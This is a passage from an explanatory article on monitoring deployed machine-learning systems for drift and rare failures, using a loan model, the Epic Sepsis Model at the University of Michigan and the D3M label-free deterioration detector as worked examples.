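# Monitoring deployed AI systems for rare failures, and deciding when to pause, retrain or update them

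## What is watched in a deployed AI system, and what can be done when it fails

An AI system is deployed once people rely on it for real work, for example when a hospital uses it on patients, a taxi company sends it out on the road, or a website opens it to the public. By then its developers have tested it, usually on data they collected beforehand, and estimated how often it is right. After deployment, the operator, meaning whoever runs the system, monitors it by recording its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterward, to check whether the estimate from testing still holds.

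Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, by crashing or returning an error. A machine-learning model, which learns its behaviour from examples, can start giving more wrong answers while the servers run normally and the answers still arrive in the right format at the usual speed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call these silent failures. Operators therefore have to measure the quality of the answers as well as check that the servers are working. Quality is much harder to measure, mostly because nobody may know the right answer when the system gives its own.

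### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and proxies

A small lender might use a model to decide on loans. It trains the model on several years of past loans, each with the applicant's income, debts and job, and whether they repaid the loan. The model then estimates the probability that a new applicant will default, and the lender turns down anyone whose probability is above a cut-off.

The lender can measure inputs, outputs, outcomes and proxy signals. Inputs are the loan applications, which the lender sees at once. It can count blank income fields or track the average age of applicants. Outputs are the model's scores and the resulting decisions, which are also available at once. If the share of refusals jumps from 20% to 35% in a week, something has changed, though the cause might be a different mix of applicants. Outcomes are whether borrowers repaid. The correct answer to a case is usually called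 its label, and the lender needs labels to measure how often the model is right. Proxy signals are easy to measure and stand in for the quality the lender cares about. A missed first payment is a proxy for a default years later. The number of times loan officers overrule the model is a less reliable proxy, because the officers make mistakes too.

Most messages to a chatbot have no single right answer to serve as a label, so operators rely mostly on proxies. They count thumbs-up clicks or have a second language model grade the chatbot's answers. Naveed and colleagues note in their 2026 review that such grades are only proxies for what a user or an expert would think. When a system acts in many steps and calls other software along the way, a good final answer can hide a bad step, so operators also record the steps.

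Labels come late because the outcome has to happen first. A lender can't be sure that a borrower will repay a five-year loan in full until the five years are up. Defaults happen sooner, so the first labels for any batch of loans are mostly defaults, which make the model look worse than it is. Applicants the lender turned down never get a label, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also make the label misleading. Suppose the model rates a borrower as risky, so the lender phones and agrees on smaller instalments, and the borrower then repays in full. The label makes the prediction look wrong, even though the lender's response to it may have prevented a default.

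Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, handle the label delay by separating measurements that need labels from those that don't. Measurements computed from inputs alone are current, while those that need labels lag by the label delay, τ, so the newest accuracy figure at time t describes the model as it was at t − τ. If a lender's labels take 18 months to arrive, its latest accuracy figure describes the model as it was 18 months ago.

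Even when labels do arrive, an average over all of them can hide a failure in a small group. Say the lender grants 10,000 loans a year and 500 default, so the model was right about 95% of the people it accepted. Of those loans, 100 went to seasonal workers, and normally 5 of them default. One year the fishing is bad and 50 of them default, so the model is right about only half of the seasonal workers it accepted. Total defaults rise from 500 to 545, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.55%, which most people would put down to noise. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, lists this among the common problems of monitoring, because failures often affect only a small part of the input range and do not show up in overall figures.

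The remedy is to compute the figures separately for each group, but this only works for groups that someone has thought to check. Figures for small groups also fluctuate by chance, so 5 defaults in 100 loans can easily become 8 the next year.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift is change over time, and its two kinds call for different reactions. Data drift (also called covariate or feature drift) is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs X, while P(Y | X), the chance that Y is the right answer given the input, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X).

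If the lender starts to advertise at universities, it will get many more applicants aged 22 with short credit histories. This is data drift. A 22-year-old with a given record is as likely to repay as before, and the model may perform well or badly on these applicants depending on how many similar people its training data included. Suppose instead that the largest employer in town is about to close. The applications show the same salaries and debts as last year's, but more of the applicants will default. This is concept drift, and the lender can't detect it from the applications alone, because the change is in how likely a given applicant is to repay.

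Data drift is easy to detect but may be harmless. Concept drift usually lowers accuracy, as Leest and colleagues note, but operators need labels to detect it directly, and labels arrive late. Many operators therefore monitor the inputs as a rough proxy for accuracy, although a model can fail while its inputs look the same.

Corrupt data add to the problem because they look like drift. If the lender's web form starts putting monthly income in the field for annual income, every applicant suddenly looks poor, even though borrowers haven't changed. Sadeghian and colleagues stress that adapting the model to such data "is an error rather than a repair", since retraining would only fit the model to the form's mistake.

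Leest and colleagues give an example in which any of these explanations could be correct. An online shop has a model that predicts which customers are about to leave, and an alert fires because page visits by younger users have dropped. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If somebody changed a data format upstream and the visits never reached the logs, an engineer should repair the pipeline. The alert is identical in all three cases, so the engineer has to tell them apart by checking things outside the model, like error logs and the marketing calendar.

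### Why edge cases escape training

Drift involves most inputs, while an edge case is a single rare or unforeseen input or situation that training and testing covered little or not at all. Edge cases occur in every deployed system, however careful its developers were.

One reason is that possible inputs far outnumber past examples. A loan form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 2²⁰ sets of answers, a little over a million. A lender with 50,000 past loans has seen at most 5% of them. Most of the missing combinations will never turn up, and for the rest the model scores a new applicant much like similar past ones. This usually works, which is why machine learning is useful. When it fails, the model still returns a score, which may look no different from the others. A camera on a moving car or a free-text box allows vastly more inputs than a loan form.

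Tests also tend to miss rare failures. Developers usually draw their test data from the same pool as their training data, so a situation missing from the pool is missing from both. Something that happens once in 100,000 applications is more likely than not to be absent from a pool of 50,000. Estimating the rate of a failure nobody has seen is a separate statistical problem. Generative systems may also answer the same input differently on different occasions, so a chatbot can fail in use on a question it handled well in testing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers, concludes that testing every possible scenario is impossible and treats monitoring as an extension of testing into everyday use.

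Conditions also change after the developers have collected their data. For example, no loan application from 2019 mentioned a pandemic support payment. Sometimes the system itself causes the change, as when applicants learn which answers improve their chances of approval and give those answers.

Some operators check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are individual inputs far from anything in the training data. Drift detection compares whole batches, so it would miss one strange application among thousands. The out-of-distribution check can help catch that application, but it doesn't flag applications that look ordinary and that the model still gets wrong.

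### From closer watching to withdrawal

An operator who believes something is wrong has roughly seven options, listed in the table from mildest to strongest. The times are rough and vary a lot between organisations.

| Response | What the lender would do | How fast it acts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | Record the odd cases, alert a person and keep the model running | At once, but the fault stays | Staff time, plus the harm from further errors |
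| Hotfix | Add a rule, outside the normal update schedule, that sends forms with blank incomes to a person | Hours to days | Less testing than usual, so a higher risk of a new fault |
| Operating restriction | Stop using the model for seasonal workers | Hours, once someone knows where the failures are | Manual work or lost business in that area |
| Rollback | Return to last year's version of the model | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready to run | Whatever the newer version did better |
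| Retraining | Train the model again on recent loans | Days to months, much of it waiting for labels | Labels, computing, testing and a new release |
| Pause | Take the model out of service until it meets stated conditions | Minutes | The whole benefit of the model in the meantime |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the model for good | Minutes to switch off, months to replace | The investment in it |

A pause takes minutes and retraining can take months, so an operator who needs both a fast response and a strong one will often roll back or restrict the system first, then retrain while that protection is in place. Sadeghian and colleagues assume in their simulations that an alert costs 5% as much as a retrain and a rollback 20%, because an alert takes up a reviewer's time and a rollback takes deployment work but no training. Deciding whether a retrain is worth its cost takes a separate calculation.

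The right response depends more on the cause of the problem than on its size. Rollback fixes a regression, which is a fault introduced by an update. It does not help with concept drift and may increase errors, because the earlier model learned from even older data. Retraining can correct for concept drift, but retraining on corrupt data builds the errors into the model. Restricting the system's use works only if the failures share a feature that the operator can recognise in advance, such as a place or a type of customer. Pausing the system requires a fallback, such as loan officers who still remember how to assess an application. In some fields the law also requires monitoring, and a regulator can force the operator to take the stronger measures.

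### Releasing an update in stages

A hotfix or retrained model may be worse than the version it replaces, so many operators first try an update on a small share of traffic. Engineers call this a canary release.

Sadeghian and colleagues describe a version with two stages. In the first, the new model handles one in five incoming cases and the old model handles the rest, while the operator scores both models on the new model's cases. If the new model performs well enough, it handles all cases in the second stage, and the old model keeps running in the background for comparison and as a backup. At either stage, the operator rolls back the update if the new model's accuracy falls below the old one's by more than a set margin, if the incoming data are corrupt, or if the new model does worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. If the labels don't arrive before a deadline, the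 update fails by default.

To replace the old model for good, the new one has to clear one more bar. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better, so the test counts only the cases on which exactly one of them is right. If the new model alone is right on a cases and the old model alone on b cases, the score is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b),

and the new model stays if z is at least 1. With a = 30 and b = 20, z is 10/√50, or about 1.4, and the update goes through. A new model that is no better than the old one would clear this bar by luck about one time in six. Sadeghian and colleagues accept that, and they are open about the fact that it falls short of a conventional significance test.

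Sadeghian and colleagues require two warning signs before rolling back an update without labels. The old and new models must disagree a lot, and the new model must give the same answer to every input while the old model's answers still vary. Disagreement alone is not enough under concept drift, because the old model is out of date and a correct new model should disagree with it. A rule based only on disagreement would therefore reject the very updates the operator needs.

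Staging slows the release of an update. With their default settings, the two stages last about 3,700 cases, including 1,600 that go by while waiting for labels, and for part of that time the old and perhaps failing model serves most of the traffic. In one set of simulations, which counted a retrain as no worse than a single wrong prediction, dropping the staged release gave a better overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Retraining is a bigger burden than that for most real operators, and an average over a simulation leaves out the kind of bad update that ends up in the news. Still, the result suggests that the protection staging gives isn't always worth the delay. A stage of a few thousand cases will catch a model that is generally worse, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one case in 100,000.

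### The state of practice

The fullest official account of how operators do all this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in spring 2025, with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities. It sorts this material into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and includes most of what this section has described. Operational monitoring covers the servers and the service, and human-factors monitoring covers how people use the system and what they get from it. The other three categories are security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society.

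Everyone at the workshops seems to have agreed that operators need to monitor their systems, but they agreed on little else. Rao and colleagues say that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are at an early stage, and one attendee told them, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Attendees asked how to tell when a model has gone stale. They wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds", the distances from a baseline at which somebody has to review the system or act. They had not settled how often to measure, or whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events. Several complained about a shortage of trustworthy labels, and one warned that pop-up surveys mostly reach people who are already unhappy. These remarks come from notes of conversations, so they are good evidence of what practitioners find hard but weak evidence of how common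 each difficulty is.

Thresholds show why agreement is slow. Suppose the lender tests 50 input fields for drift every day, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alert when nothing is wrong. That makes one false alarm every two days on average. After a month, people stop reading the alerts. If the lender loosens the thresholds, alerts become rare and the 45 extra defaults among seasonal workers go unnoticed. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often set such rules on their own judgement and leave the reasons in chat threads or private notes, where the next team won't find them.

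*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners. Of these, 77% monitor their systems in service. Another 11% don't monitor and report no problems, but they might not have noticed any. Finding and fixing a problem takes one to two days for 44% of respondents, and from three days to more than a week for about 40%. Two-thirds work in teams of ten or fewer, and the researchers recruited many of them through LinkedIn, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest AI companies. Few respondents named missing labels as a major difficulty, although the NIST workshops and the research literature both treat it as one. This may be because only about a third of the sample answered that question, or because teams that mainly watch response times and error counts never reach the point of needing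 labels.

The literature also concentrates on what is easy to measure. A November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and the rest are mostly websites of companies and projects that offer monitoring tools. Only two of the sources describe monitoring for concept drift. Of the 78 that present a method or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live service. Many tools are therefore on sale, but there is little evidence about which of them catch real failures.

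Methods for responding to failures are less developed than methods for detecting them. The automated responses in the review are mainly guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable outputs, and automatic retraining. Preset conditions usually trigger both, regardless of what caused the problem. Finding the cause is the most widely reported difficulty (31 sources), and engineers still do most of that work by hand. Attendees at the NIST workshops also said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly is found, or who has the authority to act. One attendee thought the strongest response was unavailable for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they are "impossible to retract". Naveed and colleagues want a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause and its severity to a response, such as rollback, a switch to a backup model or human review. They would first use it to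 advise the engineer on duty, and would automate a response only after it had proved correct.

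## A hospital sepsis alert that was switched off when the patients changed

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that alerted staff to possible sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, so a system that gives a few hours' warning could save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, a risk score built into Epic Systems' patient-records software.

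COVID-19 was the immediate reason for switching off the alert. Later research found that the model had also performed poorly before the pandemic, which a monitor that detects only change would have missed.

### How the score becomes an alert

Epic released the original version in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalised logistic regression. Such a model turns entries in the patient's record into numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. "Penalised" means that training discouraged large weights, so that chance patterns in the data would have less influence. Epic set the weights using pooled records from three health care organisations, not including Michigan. The inputs include antibiotic treatment, which turns out to be important.

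The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes during a patient's stay. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, as Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor and researcher, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Michigan's operations committee chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. Staff therefore got alerts about patients who, by the model's estimate, probably wouldn't develop sepsis. This is defensible because missing a case can be fatal. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Moving it can't reduce both, because that doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients.

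### The alerts in April 2020

Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its nurses were reporting a surge in sepsis alerts. Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee for clinical AI, later said the alert levels "felt untenable". The committee turned the alerts off.

In their 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues blame dataset shift, a term that covers both data drift and concept drift. The pandemic seems to have caused both, and a model with fixed weights can't adjust to either. The mix of patients changed, and so did the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a feverish patient was now much more likely to have a virus.

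Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression was right and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They took the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day. The number of patients had fallen by 35% and the number of alerts had risen by 43%, so daily alerts per 1,000 patients rose from 94 to 205. Two weeks later the rate was 230.

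The alert rate rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients who rarely set off alerts. But if only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have made a rate of 144 per 1,000. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as more likely to have sepsis.

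It is less clear whether the alerts also became less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious but give no error rate, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well among those with and without COVID-19. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts presumably concerned people in real danger. Even a correct alert may have been of little use, though, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus.

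The evidence for switching the alert off was therefore mostly about workload, which the hospital could judge without waiting for labels. Retraining was hardly an option in April 2020, because the model came with fixed weights and few hospitals had many COVID-19 records to learn from. A higher threshold would have reduced alerts but missed more bacterial sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong, Cao and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts. "Paused" fits better, because the software kept calculating scores for the rest of 2020 and Michigan was using the original model's alerts again before it moved to a new version in November 2024. Neither team reports what conditions the hospital set for turning the alerts back on.

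The letter also contains a checklist for catching future shifts. Many of its examples are more ordinary than a pandemic. A routine software update can change the definition of a variable that the model uses, and a hospital that takes over rural clinics gets a different mix of patients. When insurers paid more for sepsis than for other conditions, doctors recorded more sepsis. For each kind of change, Finlayson and colleagues give one job to the governance committee, such as tracking the model's accuracy, and another to frontline clinicians, mostly to report when the scores stop making sense. They also want clinicians who report a problem to be told that it has been noted.

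### How accurate the original model was

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on Michigan's records from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, according to a definition based on US government criteria and diagnosis codes.

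Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The Epic model got 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't show what staff would experience at the threshold of 6. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the results come to roughly this (the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding):

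| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 22 out of 66, or 33%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, 22 out of 181, or 12%. The alert burden is the work the alerts create: staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. In 17 of the 22 cases the model caught, doctors had given antibiotics in good time anyway. That leaves about 5 patients per 1,000 whom the alert might have helped, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

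Epic disputed the study. In a statement that TechTarget published, a spokesperson said that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. The spokesperson also said that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". The point about the 183 patients is fair, since even one early treatment can save a life. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Michigan used 6, which was within Epic's own range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, because the later version, which hospitals can train on their own patients, performs better.

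Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definition, and called for more regulatory oversight of such software.

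The original model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Why the outcome data mislead

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, as with the borrower whom the lender phoned. This complicates the obvious way for a hospital to monitor a sepsis model, which is to compare its alerts with who went on to develop sepsis.

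Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are heading for sepsis, and the model flags 30 of them and 100 others. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 23% of its alerts are right. Doctors act on the alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 15 of the 30. The records now show 35 sepsis cases, of which the model flagged 15. Its sensitivity seems to have dropped to 43%, and only 12% of its alerts seem right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this problem for medical AI in general: the more a model improves patients' outcomes, the more its measured accuracy understates its real accuracy.

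The records can also make the model look better than it is. Doctors can't review hundreds of thousands of stays by hand, so researchers use rules to pick out the sepsis cases. Under the common Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics at around the same time, and has sepsis if there was also organ dysfunction. An alert encourages doctors to order both. Suppose early treatment prevents nothing, but doctors order cultures and antibiotics for the 100 patients with false alerts, 10 of whom have organ dysfunction for some other reason. Those 10 now count as sepsis cases, so the model appears to have caught 40 of 60 cases, a sensitivity of 67%, though it is no better than before. The rules also leave out patients with sepsis whom nobody treats.

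A hospital usually can't tell from its records which of these effects is larger. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep a good AUC while harming patients. For example, if doctors withhold an intensive treatment from patients a model predicts are unlikely to survive, more of those patients die and the predictions look accurate. A fall in AUC may mean that the model is helping patients, so removing it could harm them.

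At Michigan, the alerts probably didn't distort the results much. Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 when they excluded stays in which staff could have received alerts, and Kamran and colleagues found 0.62 when they included such stays.

A bigger problem at Michigan was that doctors often suspect sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and their orders go into the record that the model uses for its inputs. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may predict sepsis well without adding to what the doctor already knows. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

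Kamran and colleagues measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times. The first calculation used every score up to discharge, including scores from after the patient had sepsis. The second used only scores up to the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria. The third used only scores up to that moment or a doctor's first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), whichever came first. At least one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases.

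| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Sepsis cases flagged, out of 49 per 1,000 stays | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 38 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 18 | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 10 | 5% |

The same model on the same patients therefore looks very good or slightly worse than chance, depending on which scores the evaluation includes. The last row is closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning.

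Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Scores from before treatment are also made earlier, with less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for the Epic model, so much of the decline may come from predicting earlier.

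A hospital can collect outcome data unaffected by the alerts by withholding them for a random sample of patients and measuring the model's accuracy on that sample. This becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts, because patients without them may get worse care. The hospital can avoid this problem by running the model silently before launch, with its scores hidden from staff on the wards.

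### The revised model

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022, with a sepsis definition that matches the international consensus. Version 2 replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients. The results above describe the old version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. That month, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live alerts.

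Three evaluations from 2026 cover version 2 in some detail. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, after each had trained the model locally and put it into service. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the model silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. The table gives some of their results as counts per 1,000 encounters, with Michigan's old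 results in the first row.

| Setting and version | AUC | Threshold | Sepsis cases | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan 2018–19, original | 0.63 | 6 | 66 | 181 | 22 |
| Michigan 2024–25, version 2, local training | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | about 190 | 25 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) 2023–24, version 2, local training | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | about 50 | 11 |
| Mass General Brigham 2024, version 2, local training | 0.89 | 9 | 29 | 212 | 24 |
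| Tufts 2024, version 2, no local training | 0.86 | 25 | 33 | 140 | 20 |

The newer studies use the Sepsis-3 definition and include people whom the emergency department sent home, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Patients well enough to go home are easy to tell from patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. At Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The new version is still clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and the original's AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites. Live alerts from version 2 may have biased that comparison somewhat in its favor by prompting the orders that define sepsis, but the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after the switch.

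The burden of false alarms has changed much less than the AUC. At Michigan, version 2 flags about as many patients per 1,000 as the original did, and 87% of those flagged don't have sepsis. Michigan's figures also exclude 30% of its sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, too early for the model to score them reliably. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

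Leakage seems to be a smaller problem than before. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used the first order for cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. Nobody on the wards saw these scores, so the alerts can't have influenced the orders.

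Tuttle and colleagues object to the usual way of calculating the AUC, which uses each patient's highest score. In their version, a sepsis patient's score comes from the eight hours before onset, while a patient without sepsis gets the highest score of the whole stay. Doctors couldn't apply this rule, because they would need to know in advance who will get sepsis and when. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. With this method, the AUC was 0.62 instead of 0.86, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one instead of 6. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar calculation with a 12-hour window and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so local training or the details of the method may matter a lot.

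Hospitals often reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones about a patient for some hours after the first, a practice Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53 in their data. They suspect that early false alarms triggered the muting, which then blocked the alerts that would have come just before sepsis.

None of these studies tested whether version 2 saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study of the original model that suggests a benefit. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, using billing codes to identify sepsis, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

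### How many hospitals check

To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts, which is a strong reason to test the model locally.

Many hospitals don't test their predictive models on their own data. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, Healthcare Dive reported, and of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Roughly a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to have checked.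 In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US health department's technology office, ASTP, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their records system in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

Such surveys record whether a hospital tested its models, which is much easier to establish than whether the test was any good. A hospital could truthfully answer that it had checked the original Epic model's accuracy on its own patients even if it had used every score up to discharge and got an AUC of 0.87.

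## An experiment in detecting model failure without knowing the right answers

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tested a way to detect a drop in a model's accuracy without waiting for labels. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), compares the model's answers with those of alternative models that fit the training data about equally well. If the alternatives disagree with the deployed model much more than usual, D3M raises an alarm. The researchers tried it on three public datasets and on records from seven hospitals.

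### Why a test for changed inputs is not enough

The older approach is to compare new inputs with the training inputs and raise an alarm if they differ. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of doing this on images. An image contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many for most statistical tests to work well. Most of the methods therefore reduce each image to a few numbers, then test whether those numbers are distributed differently in the new data.

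The best method overall used the classifier itself for the first step. A classifier for handwritten digits gives ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. For each digit, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the cut-off probability below which the share of images differs most between the old and new data, and checks whether chance could explain the gap. Each of the ten tests uses a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This method detected 47% of the simulated changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000.

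Like any check for data drift, this method may detect a harmless change. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and then ran it on photographs taken from the other side. A drift test correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They even found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

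A large enough sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant, so collecting more data doesn't help. Measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Rabanser and colleagues suggested a partial remedy. A second classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and an expert labels the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of those wrong, the change is probably harmful. The expert has to label only one input in 100 to 1,000, but even that is impossible if nobody can know the right answers yet.

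### How D3M works

Many models can fit the same training data. Suppose a lender's records include thousands of borrowers aged 30 to 60 and none over 80. Models that fit those records will mostly make similar predictions for a 45-year-old, but they may make very different predictions for an 85-year-old. Disagreement between models is therefore a sign that the training data don't determine the answer, and that the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

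D3M gets its alternatives from the deployed model, a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary network gives one score for each class, while this layer gives a range of plausible scores. For an input x, it outputs a normal distribution for each class's score, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). Training rewards the network for giving the right label a high probability and penalises distributions that differ greatly from a standard normal, which keeps the variances from shrinking to zero. To answer, the deployed model averages each class's probability over the plausible scores and picks the class with the highest average.

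To produce one alternative answer, D3M draws a score for each class at random from these distributions. It divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, τ, converts them into probabilities, and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely classes a better chance. D3M does this for every input in a batch of m inputs, and calculates the disagreement rate of alternative k:

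d_k = (number of inputs on which alternative k differs from the deployed model) / m.

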